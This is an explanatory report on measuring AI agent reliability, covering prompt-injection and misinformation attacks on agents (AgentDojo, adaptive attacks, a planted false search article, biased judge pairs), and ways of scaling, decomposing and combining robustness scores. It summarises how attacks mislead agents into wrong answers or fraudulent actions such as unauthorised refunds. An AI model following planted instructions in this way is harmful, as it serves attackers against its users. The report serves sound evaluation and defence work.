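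This way of scoring comes from research on image classifiers. The attacker could usually change each pixel by only a small fixed amount, so that a person would still see the same picture. AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks from 2020, counts an image as correctly classified only if the classifier withstands every attack in the set. Nasr and colleagues explain that such algorithms, which need little computation, broke defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any human could. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less dependable, and expert humans routinely outperform them. There is therefore no equally convincing standard set of attacks for agents. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add new attacks.

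A determined attacker can succeed far more often than a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences tested on AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. GPT-5.4's loss of less than two points on AgentDojo could likewise understate the loss a determined attacker would cause.

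An attack's success rate also depends on which model the attack was built to defeat. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reused attacks that an automated attacker had tuned against GPT-5.1. On web browsing tasks with hidden instructions, they succeeded 62.2% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and never against Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks tuned against Opus 4.6 might do better. A model can also resist an attacker better because it was trained on that attacker's attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. But OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the model resists other attackers.

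### One false article

An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Agents could search the articles and read as many as they liked within 100 rounds. In the attacked condition, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first set of search results. In their example, several articles correctly give the maximum fine under an invented law as $2.5 million, and the false one gives it as $8.7 million.

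The agents answered 587 questions ten times in each condition. With the false article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7% and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. GPT-5 averaged almost the same number of searches and readings in both conditions, 6.45 without the article and 6.61 with it.

The design supports the main result because the questions and the other articles were the same in both conditions, the true evidence remained available, and a different company's model graded the answers. The instructions also warned the agents that some sources were unreliable and told them to compare several, although the paper says it avoided such advice.

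It is less clear why accuracy fell so far. Shah and Ozgur tested the false article only in the top position, so they can't separate the effect of a high ranking from the effect of a persuasive false article anywhere in the results. Their grader recorded whether each wrong answer matched the planted claim, but the paper doesn't report how many did. The 46.9-point loss therefore measures task failure, and the attacker's success rate is unknown. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

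Shah and Ozgur call their result a lower bound on vulnerability, or equivalently an upper bound on the worst-case score. The attacker placed one article and never revised it after seeing the agent's answer. On these questions, against an attacker with at least that budget, GPT-5's worst-case score is at most about 18%. This figure doesn't apply to a shop whose agent reads only the shop's own policy pages, because that shop faces a different attacker.

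### Judges under added bias

Language models used as judges can also lose accuracy when someone tries to mislead them. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on picking the better of two answers. It compared their results on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, with their results on JudgeBench-Pro, which has 1,178 pairs with added features meant to bias a judge. The average loss ranged from 10.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

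Each average combines the losses on knowledge questions, reasoning questions and a stricter test, where the judge had to pick the right answer in both orders of the pair. It is therefore not a simple loss of accuracy. The two benchmarks also have different numbers of pairs, so some of the loss could come from a harder selection of questions.

The separate results are more informative. Haiku 4.5 chose correctly on 73.1% of the ordinary knowledge pairs but only 29.7% of the biased ones, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The added features had evidently pushed the judge towards the wrong answer, which is closer to a successful attack than to confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 17.7 points on the knowledge pairs and nothing on the reasoning pairs.

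If a language model grades an agent under attack, a planted instruction that fools the agent may also fool the grader and spoil the test. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore used programs to grade the agents instead.

### Whether people would fail too

If people fail an attacked test as often as the agent does, the attack may have made the task impossible. Shah and Ozgur had people answer 50 questions from one of their worlds, using the same search tool as the agents. The participants scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were still answerable and missing evidence can't explain GPT-5's much larger loss.

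Shah and Ozgur present the comparison with people only as a check that the questions were solvable. The figures shouldn't be used to measure how much better people are than the agents, because participants answered each question in both conditions. Some had already found the right answer before they saw the false article, whereas the agents started afresh each time. They also don't explain how 50 answers can give a score of 93%, which would mean 46.5 correct answers.

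A larger comparison with humans would help a shop decide whether to replace its clerks. If a forged message from a manager fools clerks 10% of the time and the agent 12%, the agent adds little risk per attempt. For the comparison to be fair, the clerks and the agent must face the same attack budget, including the same number of attempts. The agent's loss should still count, because the shop pays for every refund it loses.

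An AI agent can also pose a greater risk than a human clerk who fails equally often. A trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next, and a clerk may become suspicious after several similar requests, whereas every copy of an agent has the same weaknesses. Anthropic points out that one malicious email, sent to a thousand inboxes, could compromise every agent that summarises it.

### Worst case or average

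In Anthropic's coding test, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 differed much more in the success rate of individual attempts than in the number of scenarios broken. With both models using extended reasoning, individual attempts succeeded 9.26% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5, a more than threefold difference. Within 200 attempts, the attacker broke 31 of the 40 scenarios for Fable 5.1 and 27 for Opus 5.

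The average is appropriate when attackers don't adapt and each success does limited damage. If a fraudster sends the same message to thousands of shops, the expected loss depends on how often such messages arrive and how often they work. An evaluator who reports an average must therefore say which attacks it covers and how often each is likely to occur.

The worst case is the appropriate measure when an attacker can retry, keep what works and share it, or when one success would do serious harm. A long record of failed attacks isn't enough to rule out such harm. Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to make it reveal a secret. If those attempts were a random sample of future attacks, the success rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But a new attacker may try something that nobody in the sample thought of, and Willison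 still advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage. Dziemian (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least once.

Many real attackers fall between these cases because they give up or get caught after a few tries. If the shop blocks an account after ten suspicious chats and the attacker can't easily open another, it should measure the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. For refunds it can't recover, it should use the worst-case result and cap the amount the agent can pay without a clerk's approval.

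## Putting the losses on a common scale

After testing an agent with reworded requests and with attacks, an evaluator has several losses to compare, often from different benchmarks and different starting scores. The choice of scale can determine which of two systems looks more fragile.

### Four measures of one loss

Suppose rewording lowers one system's score from 90% to 72% and another's from 45% to 36%, on multiple-choice questions with four options.

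| Measure | 90% to 72% | 45% to 36% | Which system lost more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 18 | 9 | The stronger |
| Retention ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 | Neither |
| Retention ratio, corrected for guessing | 0.72 | 0.55 | The weaker |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.25 | 0.37 | The stronger |

Points lost is the number of extra failures per 100 requests. If 1,000 customers a day reworded their requests, the stronger system would fail 180 more of them than before and the weaker one 90 more. But a system that starts at 10% can't lose more than ten points, however fragile it is.

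The retention ratio, which is the stressed score divided by the raw score, measures how much of its original performance a system kept. Rabanser and colleagues use it to measure robustness separately from capability. The two systems look equally robust if we count successes, but not if we count failures. The stronger system's failure rate rose 2.8-fold, from 10% to 28%, while the weaker system's rose 1.2-fold, from 55% to 64%. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by the original score is one of several ways to separate robustness from capability.

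The ratio also flatters systems that guess. A system that picks answers at random scores about 25% in any wording, so its retention ratio is 1. To correct for this, assume that a system knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest:

score = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 0.25)/0.75

By this formula, the share of questions the stronger system knew fell from 86.7% to 62.7%, and the share the weaker system knew fell from 26.7% to 14.7%. The weaker system kept only 55% of what it knew. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives a formula of the same form, Cohen's kappa, for removing chance agreement between two raters.

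The correction is accurate only if a system guesses blindly when it doesn't know the answer. A system that can rule out all but two options will guess right half the time, and a misled system can do worse than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 29.7% on biased pairs of answers, where guessing would give 50%, so the correction gives it a "knowledge" of −41%. On the shop's tasks, an agent can hardly ever book the right return by luck, so the correction changes almost nothing. The exception is tasks where the agent should do nothing, such as refusing a fraudulent refund. An agent that never does anything would pass all of these, so the evaluator should use its score as the chance level.

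Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 72% means odds of about 2.6 to 1. The stronger system's odds therefore fell by a factor of 3.5, which is a loss of 1.25 in log-odds. The weaker system's odds fell by a factor of only 1.45.

This scale measures how much harder the change made the questions. In the Rasch model, a standard model of test results that Truong and Koyejo use throughout their book, a system's log-odds of answering a question correctly equal its ability minus the question's difficulty. If a new wording adds the same difficulty for every system, their log-odds on that question all fall by the same amount. Here the falls differ, which suggests that rewording added more difficulty for the stronger system than for the weaker one. Guessing explains part of the difference, because it keeps the weaker system's score up. The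 falls are 1.35 and 0.75 when calculated from k instead of the scores. The comparison is also approximate, because the model applies to single questions and these figures are averages over many.

On a 100-question test, a fall from 99% to 98% means one more wrong answer, but it lowers the log-odds by 0.70, almost twice as much as the weaker system's loss of nine questions does. At exactly 100%, the log-odds are infinite.

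The shop should use points, or just the stressed scores, because it pays for each failed request. A researcher who wants ratios from multiple-choice benchmarks should correct for guessing first. Log-odds are better for checking whether a change affects strong and weak systems equally, and effective robustness uses a similar scale. Publishing the raw score, the stressed score and the chance level lets readers calculate all four measures.

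### What happens when ratios stop at 1

A score sometimes rises when the test changes. In one of Romanou and colleagues' tests, where the prompt included a few worked examples, Qwen3-32B scored 77.9% on the original questions and 79.3% after a program removed some of the spaces between words, a retention ratio of 1.02. Missing spaces are unlikely to help a model, so the increase was probably due to chance.

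Rabanser and colleagues cap ratios at 1, which stops lucky results from raising a score but lets unlucky ones lower it. Suppose rewording has no effect on an agent and the measured ratio has a standard error of 0.05. Without the cap, the results would fall equally often above and below 1 and average 1. With it, the upper half all become 1 and the lower half stay where they are, so the expected result is

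1 − 0.05/√(2π) ≈ 0.98

The agent appears to have lost 2% of its performance when it has lost nothing. In general, the false loss is about 0.4 times the standard error.

A standard error of 0.05 is realistic. An agent like the mixed one described earlier always solves 60% of the tasks and solves the rest half the time. If an evaluator runs it five times on each of 26 tasks, the number that Rabanser and colleagues took from τ-bench, and five more times on reworded versions, the ratio's standard error is about 0.05. With 165 tasks, the size of their other benchmark, the standard error would be about 0.02 and the false loss less than 1%, so noise creates larger discounts on small test sets.

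Princeton University's robustness score averages three of these ratios, but averaging doesn't remove the bias, because the cap can only lower a ratio. The bias is greatest for agents that lost nothing. An agent with a true ratio of 0.90 is hardly affected at the same standard error, since its measured ratio seldom exceeds 1. The cap therefore makes a true gap of 0.10 between a robust agent and a fragile one look like 0.08.

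Weak systems are affected most, because their ratios have a smaller denominator. Suppose the difference between the original and reworded scores has a standard error of four points. For a system that scores 90%, the ratio's standard error is 0.04. For one that scores 45%, it is 0.09, and correcting for guessing, which removes a different distortion, raises it to 0.20. With a standard error of 0.20, the weaker system would appear to lose 8% of its knowledge even if rewording didn't affect it.

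Evaluators should keep the ratios that exceed 1 and report an interval around each. They can also reduce the noise by using the same tasks in both conditions and comparing the results task by task, a method that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends for comparing models. For example, the steady agent falls from 80% to 70% when customers reword their requests. The standard error of that ten-point loss would be 5.7 points if each condition used a different set of 115 tasks. It would be 2.8 points if both conditions used the same 115 tasks and rewording never turned a failure into a success.

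Reporting only the most damaging of several changes creates a similar bias. If six changes are all harmless and each changed score has an independent standard error of two points, the worst of the six will appear to lower the score by about 2.5 points on average. An evaluator who wants to report the loss from the worst wording should pick that wording using one set of runs and measure the loss on another.

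### Counting the same failures twice

If the evaluator runs each wording once and counts how often the result changes, random failures look like sensitivity to wording. A further deduction for poor repeatability would count those failures twice.

Romanou and colleagues split the variance in each model's results into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They call these shares upper bounds on the effect of changing a question, because they ran each version only once and couldn't separate that effect from random variation.

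The bound will be close to the true value for a model that nearly always repeats its answers, but it could be far too high for an agent. The erratic agent solves every task four times in five regardless of wording, so with enough wordings this method would attribute all of its variance to the wording.

Average scores avoid most of this problem. The erratic agent averages 80% on both the original and the reworded requests, so its retention ratio is 1, apart from sampling error. An evaluator who measures the loss from rewording as a difference or ratio of averages can therefore also report outcome consistency without counting random failures twice.

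Losses from rewording and from attacks can also overlap. Suppose the shop's agent loses track of the returns policy when a message is long and rambling. Some honest customers write that way, and an attacker may do it on purpose. If the agent scores 80% normally, 70% on rambling requests and 40% under attack, subtracting both losses from 80% leaves 30%. But if the agent also fails under attack on every task it fails because of rambling, it would still solve 40% of the tasks when it faces both.

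The evaluator can find out by testing the two together. A score near 40% would mean the losses overlap completely, while a score near 30% would mean they affect different tasks. A score below 30% would mean each makes the other worse. Romanou and colleagues saw losses compound when they applied pairs of changes to Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single change did, and the order of the two changes mattered. None of these changes was an attack, so the result doesn't establish how rewording and attacks combine.

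### Crossing tasks, wordings and runs

To separate the effect of wording from random variation, the evaluator has to run every task in every wording several times. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Here is a small example with four tasks and two wordings, assuming enough runs to know each success rate exactly:

| Task | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Return a bottle | 100% | 100% |
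| Exchange a chair | 100% | 60% |
| Cancel an order | 100% | 100% |
| Return one item and exchange another | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 80% | 70% |

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance in such results among its sources. Classical test theory has a single error term, whereas generalizability theory has one for each feature of the test that could have been different. For this design, a single result is the sum of

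overall average + task effect + wording effect + task-by-wording effect + run effect

The task-by-wording effect covers changes of wording that matter for some tasks and not for others. In the example, the variances are:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between tasks | 0.1075 | 57% |
| Wording, same effect on every task | 0.0025 | 1% |
| Wording, different effects on different tasks | 0.0075 | 4% |
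| Runs of the same task in the same wording | 0.0700 | 37% |
| Total | 0.1875 | 100% (rounded) |

The run variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the eight success rates. The two wording variances add up to 0.01, all from the chair exchange, where each rate is 20 points from the task's average of 80%. That gives 0.2² = 0.04 for the task, or 0.01 averaged over the four tasks. With one run per wording, the evaluator could not have separated the wording variances from the run variance, and would have attributed up to 43% of the variance to wording instead of 5%.

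Truong and Koyejo's introduction to the theory lists runs, random seeds and prompt variants as examples of one source, the "occasion". An evaluator who groups them this way can't tell random variation from sensitivity to wording, so it is better to give each its own term.

With only a few runs, observed success rates also vary by chance. If an agent's true rate on a task is 80%, its observed rate over five runs has a standard deviation of 18 points. Evaluators therefore usually estimate the variances with a mixed model, a regression that treats the tasks and wordings as samples from larger populations and accounts for the variation expected from runs alone. The model also works when some results are missing. Kishore (2026) randomly deleted 3% of 7,200 simulated ratings in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on language models as graders, and no variance estimate changed by more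 than 0.001.

Pass-or-fail results often call for a log-odds version of the model, like the one NIST applied to 22 language models, so the choice of scale matters again. If rewording lowers one system's score from 90% to 72% and another's from 45% to 36%, the two are equally sensitive to wording when losses are measured as ratios, but the first is more sensitive when they are measured in points or log-odds.

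### What a share of variance means

A weakness can account for a small share of the variance and still cause a large loss. In the example, rewording lowers the average score by ten points, which would mean 100 more failures per 1,000 requests for the shop, yet the effect common to all tasks is about 1% of the variance. The evaluator can use the variance shares to decide what to sample more of, and the loss in points to estimate how many more failures the weakness would cause.

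Shares of variance from different studies may not be comparable either. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to their changes. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, attributes 2.7% to the wording of the prompt on the same benchmark, or 6.1% in a log-odds model. Romanou and colleagues divided up the variance of individual answers, included typos and stray characters among their changes, and couldn't remove random variation. Messing divided up the uncertainty in the average score over 200 questions, using four sound wordings and eight runs of each combination. Accuracy across those wordings ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

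One badly worded prompt can greatly change the result. Messing left out a fifth version of the prompt that didn't tell the models to answer with a letter. As a result of that omission in the prompt, many replies were cut off before they reached an answer, and counting them as wrong would have raised the share attributed to wording to 70%.

### Where to spend the runs

The variances also let the evaluator predict how precise a larger test would be. For an average score, the squared standard error is

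task/T + wording/V + task-by-wording/(T × V) + run/(T × V × R)

where T, V and R are the numbers of tasks, wordings and runs, and each word stands for that source's variance. If the variances in the example held across the shop's full range of requests, a test with 115 tasks would give these results:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 115 | 6.4 points |
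| One wording, five runs | 575 | 6.0 points |
| Five wordings, one run of each | 575 | 4.0 points |
| Five wordings, five runs of each | 2,875 | 3.8 points |

Dividing the same 575 runs among five wordings is much better than using one wording for all of them. With a single wording, adding tasks or runs could not bring the standard error below five points, because neither reduces the wording term. In a simulation on MMLU data, Messing found that running each question three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as allocating the same budget based on estimated variances.

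Repeated runs are still needed to measure repeatability and to separate random variation from the task-by-wording effect. A sensible plan is to start with a small crossed pilot, then spread the remaining runs over more tasks and wordings. At the 61 cents per run used earlier, a pilot with 30 tasks, five wordings and five runs of each combination would cost the shop about $460.

The evaluator must also check that each repeat is a new response. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used language models to grade other models' answers and requested each grade three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeat requests returned a stored copy of an earlier reply because the service relaying the requests was saving responses. This would have made the graders appear perfectly consistent. Anand noticed only because the replies had identical ID codes.

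When comparing systems, the evaluator should also vary anything else that might favour one of them, such as the software around the model. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The published intervals accounted only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Once the intervals also accounted for the choice of tasks and software, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

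## Combining the results into one score

The shop now has three success rates for the steady agent: 80% on ordinary requests, 70% on reworded ones and 40% under attack. Suppose a rival agent scores 95%, 90% and 5% under the same conditions. Which agent looks better depends on the rule for combining the scores. Rules differ in how much compensation they allow, meaning how far a high score in one condition can make up for a low score in another.

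### Five rules and the compensation they allow

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, it is an ordinary average, which is 63.3% for both agents. A point gained in one condition then always makes up for a point lost in another, even if the agent was already failing in the condition where it lost the point.

An evaluator can multiply the scores together. For the steady agent, this gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224, which is the chance that three separate requests, one from each condition, all succeed if their results are independent. A zero in any condition makes the product zero. The product also shrinks as the evaluator adds components, so a system that scores 90% on each of five components gets only 0.59. The geometric mean undoes this shrinkage by taking the cube root of a product of three scores, or the fifth root of a product of five. It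 ranks systems in the same order as the product.

The minimum depends only on the lowest score, so raising the others doesn't change it. The steady agent could improve from 80% to 95% on ordinary requests, and its minimum would still be 40%.

The generalized mean covers the average, the geometric mean and the minimum with one adjustable number, the exponent p:

generalized mean = (average of s^p)^(1/p)

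Here s stands for each score in turn. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls further. A lower p makes a weakness harder to offset. If the steady agent lost one point under attack, its score on ordinary requests would have to rise by about one point to restore the mean at p = 1, two points at p = 0 and four at p = −1.

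Expected success is the average of the success rates on ordinary, shifted and adversarial requests, weighted by the use mix, which is the assumed share of each type. If 70% of the shop's requests are ordinary, 28% use different wording and 2% are attacks, the steady agent's expected success is 0.70 × 80% + 0.28 × 70% + 0.02 × 40%, or 76.4%.

| Rule | Steady agent (80%, 70%, 40%) | Rival (95%, 90%, 5%) |
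|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Geometric mean | 60.7% | 35.0% |
| Harmonic mean | 57.9% | 13.5% |
| Minimum | 40.0% | 5.0% |
| Expected success | 76.4% | 91.8% |

The shop can check expected success, which is an advantage over the other rules. If the use mix is right, about 764 of every 1,000 requests should succeed with the steady agent and about 918 with the rival. Full compensation is also correct here as long as every failure does equal harm, because one customer served then makes up for one customer failed.

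Failures under attack may cost the shop much more than other failures. Of the 20 attacks in every 1,000 requests, the rival would fail 19 and the steady agent 12. If the shop loses money it can't recover each time, it should set a pass mark for attacks before comparing the agents' expected success.

### Averaging accuracy with retention ratios

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, averaged five measures of image classifiers. This is the Stanford study of more than 500 models that CSET summarises. Each measure runs from 0 to 1:

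- accuracy on familiar kinds of image
- the retention ratio under distribution shift, averaged over two real shifts, such as new cameras or another hospital, and one mild artificial one
- the retention ratio under a standard set of automated attacks, which could change each pixel by about 1% of its range
- calibration, which is high when a model that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time
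- detection of unfamiliar inputs, which is how well the model separates images from its own task from images that have nothing to do with it

The measures don't all have the same baseline. A model that can't tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones still gets 0.5 for detection, the score from guessing, which adds 0.1 to its total.

The team tested 234 existing models and 287 that it trained itself. The models identified animals in wildlife photographs, land use in satellite images or cancer in tissue samples. After removing the average differences between training methods, the team checked whether models that did better on one measure also did better on another. For most pairs of measures, one explained less than 20% of the variation in the other. The clearest exception was that, on all three tasks, models that kept more of their accuracy on shifted images were also better calibrated.

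Some of this independence may come from how the measures are defined. On two of the three tasks, accuracy on shifted images rose with accuracy on familiar ones, and dividing the first by the second removes much of that relationship. A figure of 20% also corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which isn't negligible. But the correlations are weak enough that the choice of combination rule matters. If the measures had risen and fallen together, any sensible rule would have ranked the models in much the same order.

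The paper reports broader gains than CSET's summary suggests. Combining the outputs of several models improved every measure except detection and raised the total score by an average of 0.12. But only adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked images, made models substantially and consistently more robust to attacks. Someone who chose a training method by its effect on the total score could pick one that gives little protection against attacks.

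The formula also has a flaw, which is easiest to see with calibration and detection left out:

| | Ordinary | Shifted | Attacked | Average of accuracy and the two ratios | Average of the three success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| System B | 90% | 72% | 54% | 0.77 | 0.72 |

System B is better in every condition but gets the lower total. System A's accuracy is low but doesn't drop, so both of its ratios are 1, which outweighs the low accuracy. With calibration and detection included, system B would get the higher total only if it beat system A by more than 0.2 on those two measures combined.

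The same flaw can make an improvement look like a decline. Call the three success rates a, b and c. The average is then

(a + b/a + c/a) / 3

The total includes ordinary accuracy, a, and also divides the other two scores, b and c, by it. A small increase in a therefore lowers the total whenever a² is less than b + c. If the steady agent improved from 80% to 90% on ordinary requests and stayed the same in the other conditions, its total would fall from 0.73 to 0.71.

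Corso and colleagues used ratios to separate robustness from accuracy, which makes sense for studying robustness on its own. They warn that a single total loses detail, and say that the application should determine the weights. But as long as the ratios keep a substantial share of the weight, an improvement in one condition can still lower the total. Averaging the success rates themselves prevents this.

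### A score that rewards inconsistency

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 language models on 39 tasks with many paraphrases of the instructions. They recommend different measures for different users. A developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product should look at the model's score with its best prompt. A company reporting on a new model should give the average over all prompts. For a chatbot whose users write their own prompts, the team proposes the Combined Performance Score:

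best × (1 − (best − average))

The bracket is meant to penalise a model that does much better with its best prompt than with a typical one, but such a model can still get a higher combined score than a steady model with the same average. If both average 0.50, the steady model scores 0.50 with every prompt and gets 0.50 × 1, or 0.50. An uneven model that scores 0.75 with its best prompt gets 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56, although it gives no more right answers on average.

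Rearranging the formula shows that this will nearly always happen:

combined score = average + (best − average) × (1 − best)

The added term is never negative, so the combined score can't be lower than the average. If two models have the same average, one whose scores vary across prompts gets a higher combined score than one that scores the same on every prompt, unless it scores 100% on its best prompt, in which case they tie.

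The effect can be large for real models. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7b scored 0.74 with its best prompt but only 0.17 on average, which gives it a combined score of 0.32. A model that scored 0.30 with every prompt would rank below it, yet people writing their own prompts would get about 1.8 times as many right answers from the lower-ranked model.

The combined score also depends on how many prompts the evaluator tries, because the best of many scores is partly luck. On one benchmark, Mizrahi and colleagues tested about 240 valid paraphrases per task on 100 examples each. If a model had a 50% chance of success on every example regardless of wording, its best prompt out of 240 would score about 64% by luck, and its combined score would be 0.55. The researchers advise developers to confirm their chosen prompt on new examples, which would remove that luck from the best score.

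*Evalita-LLM* (Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues, 2025) later used the Combined Performance Score for a benchmark of ten Italian tasks, each with several prompts. The plain average is a better measure for people who write their own prompts. An evaluator worried about uneven results could add the average over the worst tenth of prompts, which falls when a model does badly with some wordings.

### Indexes that leave out accuracy

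The overall index in the Princeton study leaves out accuracy altogether. Rabanser and colleagues average three parts with equal weights:

- Consistency is the average of how far repeated runs agree in their outcomes, their actions, and their use of time and money.
- Predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.
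- Robustness is the average of the retention ratios for tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests.

They omit accuracy because they want the index to measure what accuracy doesn't, such as whether an agent always fails on the same tasks. One objection is that a capable enough agent would automatically be reliable. They accept this for an agent that is never wrong, but they expect models to remain far from perfect because researchers keep making benchmarks harder.

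Rabanser and colleagues also leave out attacks, which their study doesn't cover, and safety, because an average would hide rare disasters.

Because the index omits accuracy, a high value doesn't mean an agent is useful. An agent that always solved the same 5% of tasks, in the same way and at the same cost, and always correctly identified which ones it had solved, would get a perfect 1. The index is informative only alongside accuracy, and the study plots the two against each other.

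Accuracy still affects the index indirectly, through predictability. An agent that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones gets its best predictability score by always stating its overall success rate. That score is 0.75 if the agent succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. It is also 0.91 if the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, because frequent failure is as predictable as frequent success.

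Averaging in two stages also gives some important results little weight. Outcome consistency is one of three measures within one of three parts, so it makes up a ninth of the index. The steady agent scores 1 on it and the erratic agent 0.36. If they were equal on everything else, their indexes would differ by only 0.07, even though their pass^5 scores are 80% and 33%. Consistency of actions has the same weight, although Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that varied approaches can be an advantage and let users leave that measure out.

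Reporting safety separately stops good consistency from offsetting a severe violation, but a large number of safe tasks can still offset it within the safety score. That score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm on 1% of tasks therefore gets 0.99, the same as an agent that commits only minor violations, with a severity of 0.25, on 4% of tasks. The shop should count serious violations directly and set its pass mark on that count.

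In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2025) also omit accuracy from their score, which averages calibration, the retention ratio on altered questions, and how well a model's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They describe models that score 0.8 or more as suitable for use with minimal supervision. That advice is unsafe, because a model that is usually wrong could reach 0.8 if it was wrong just as often on altered questions and its uncertainty accurately reflected its errors.

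Their calibration measure also depends on which other models are in the comparison, because the worst one always gets zero. Falcon-7B, a small open model, had an average gap of 6.2 points between its confidence and accuracy, which scores 0 on this scale but would score 0.88 on the fixed scale that Corso and colleagues use. The published totals are unreliable too. Falcon-7B's three components average 0.31, but the paper gives its total as 0.52.

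### Limiting compensation

If an average hides weaknesses, a rule with less compensation might seem safer. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied this idea to ten ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The abilities include mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory. GPT-5's average was 58% of the level of a well-educated adult. Fourati recalculated it as a generalized mean with exponents from 1 down to −1:

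| Exponent p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the whole range | 7% | 24% |

The coherence measure, in the last row, fell to 24% for GPT-5 mainly because the model scored zero for storing long-term memories. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean and every generalized mean with a negative exponent to zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth of the full score.

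That tiny floor has a large effect on the scores. With a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% and its coherence measure 36%. No memory test can distinguish an ability of 0.0001% from one of 1%, so much of the fall from 58% to 24% depends on an arbitrary constant. An evaluator who uses a geometric or harmonic mean should base the floor on the smallest ability the test can detect, and report how the result changes with other floors.

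The argument for limiting compensation is that abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning needs memory, so a system with no lasting memory may be unable to use its other strengths. Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scores roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common scale.

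The coherence measure concerns uneven abilities, and the argument from dependence is less convincing for failures under attack, rewording or repetition. For example, a weakness to forged messages doesn't make an agent any worse at helping Mei Davis return her water bottle. When one kind of failure is intolerable, setting a pass mark is clearer than choosing an exponent. A manager can decide that attackers may succeed in at most 1% of attempts, but would struggle to choose between p = 0 and p = −0.5.

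### What multiplication assumes

Evaluators may be tempted to treat each retention ratio as a discount and apply one after another. The steady agent keeps 87.5% of its raw score when customers reword their requests and 50% under attack, so its adjusted score would be

0.80 × 0.875 × 0.50 = 0.35

But 35% is lower than the success rate in any of the three conditions the shop tested. It is an estimate of success on requests that are both reworded and hostile, which may be a small part of the shop's traffic. An honest customer who uses unusual words has a 70% chance of success. If the shop used 35% as its overall success rate, it would expect to serve 350 of every 1,000 customers, compared with 764 under the use mix above.

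Even for requests that combine both conditions, multiplying assumes that an attack defeats the same share of tasks after rewording as before. The agent solves 70 of 100 tasks after rewording, and an attack defeats half of the 80 it originally solved, so multiplying gives 35%. This is correct only if the tasks the agent still solves after rewording are as vulnerable to attack as the others. Depending on how the losses overlap, the true figure could be as high as 40% or below 30%. If the combined condition matters, the evaluator should test it and give it its own share of the use mix.

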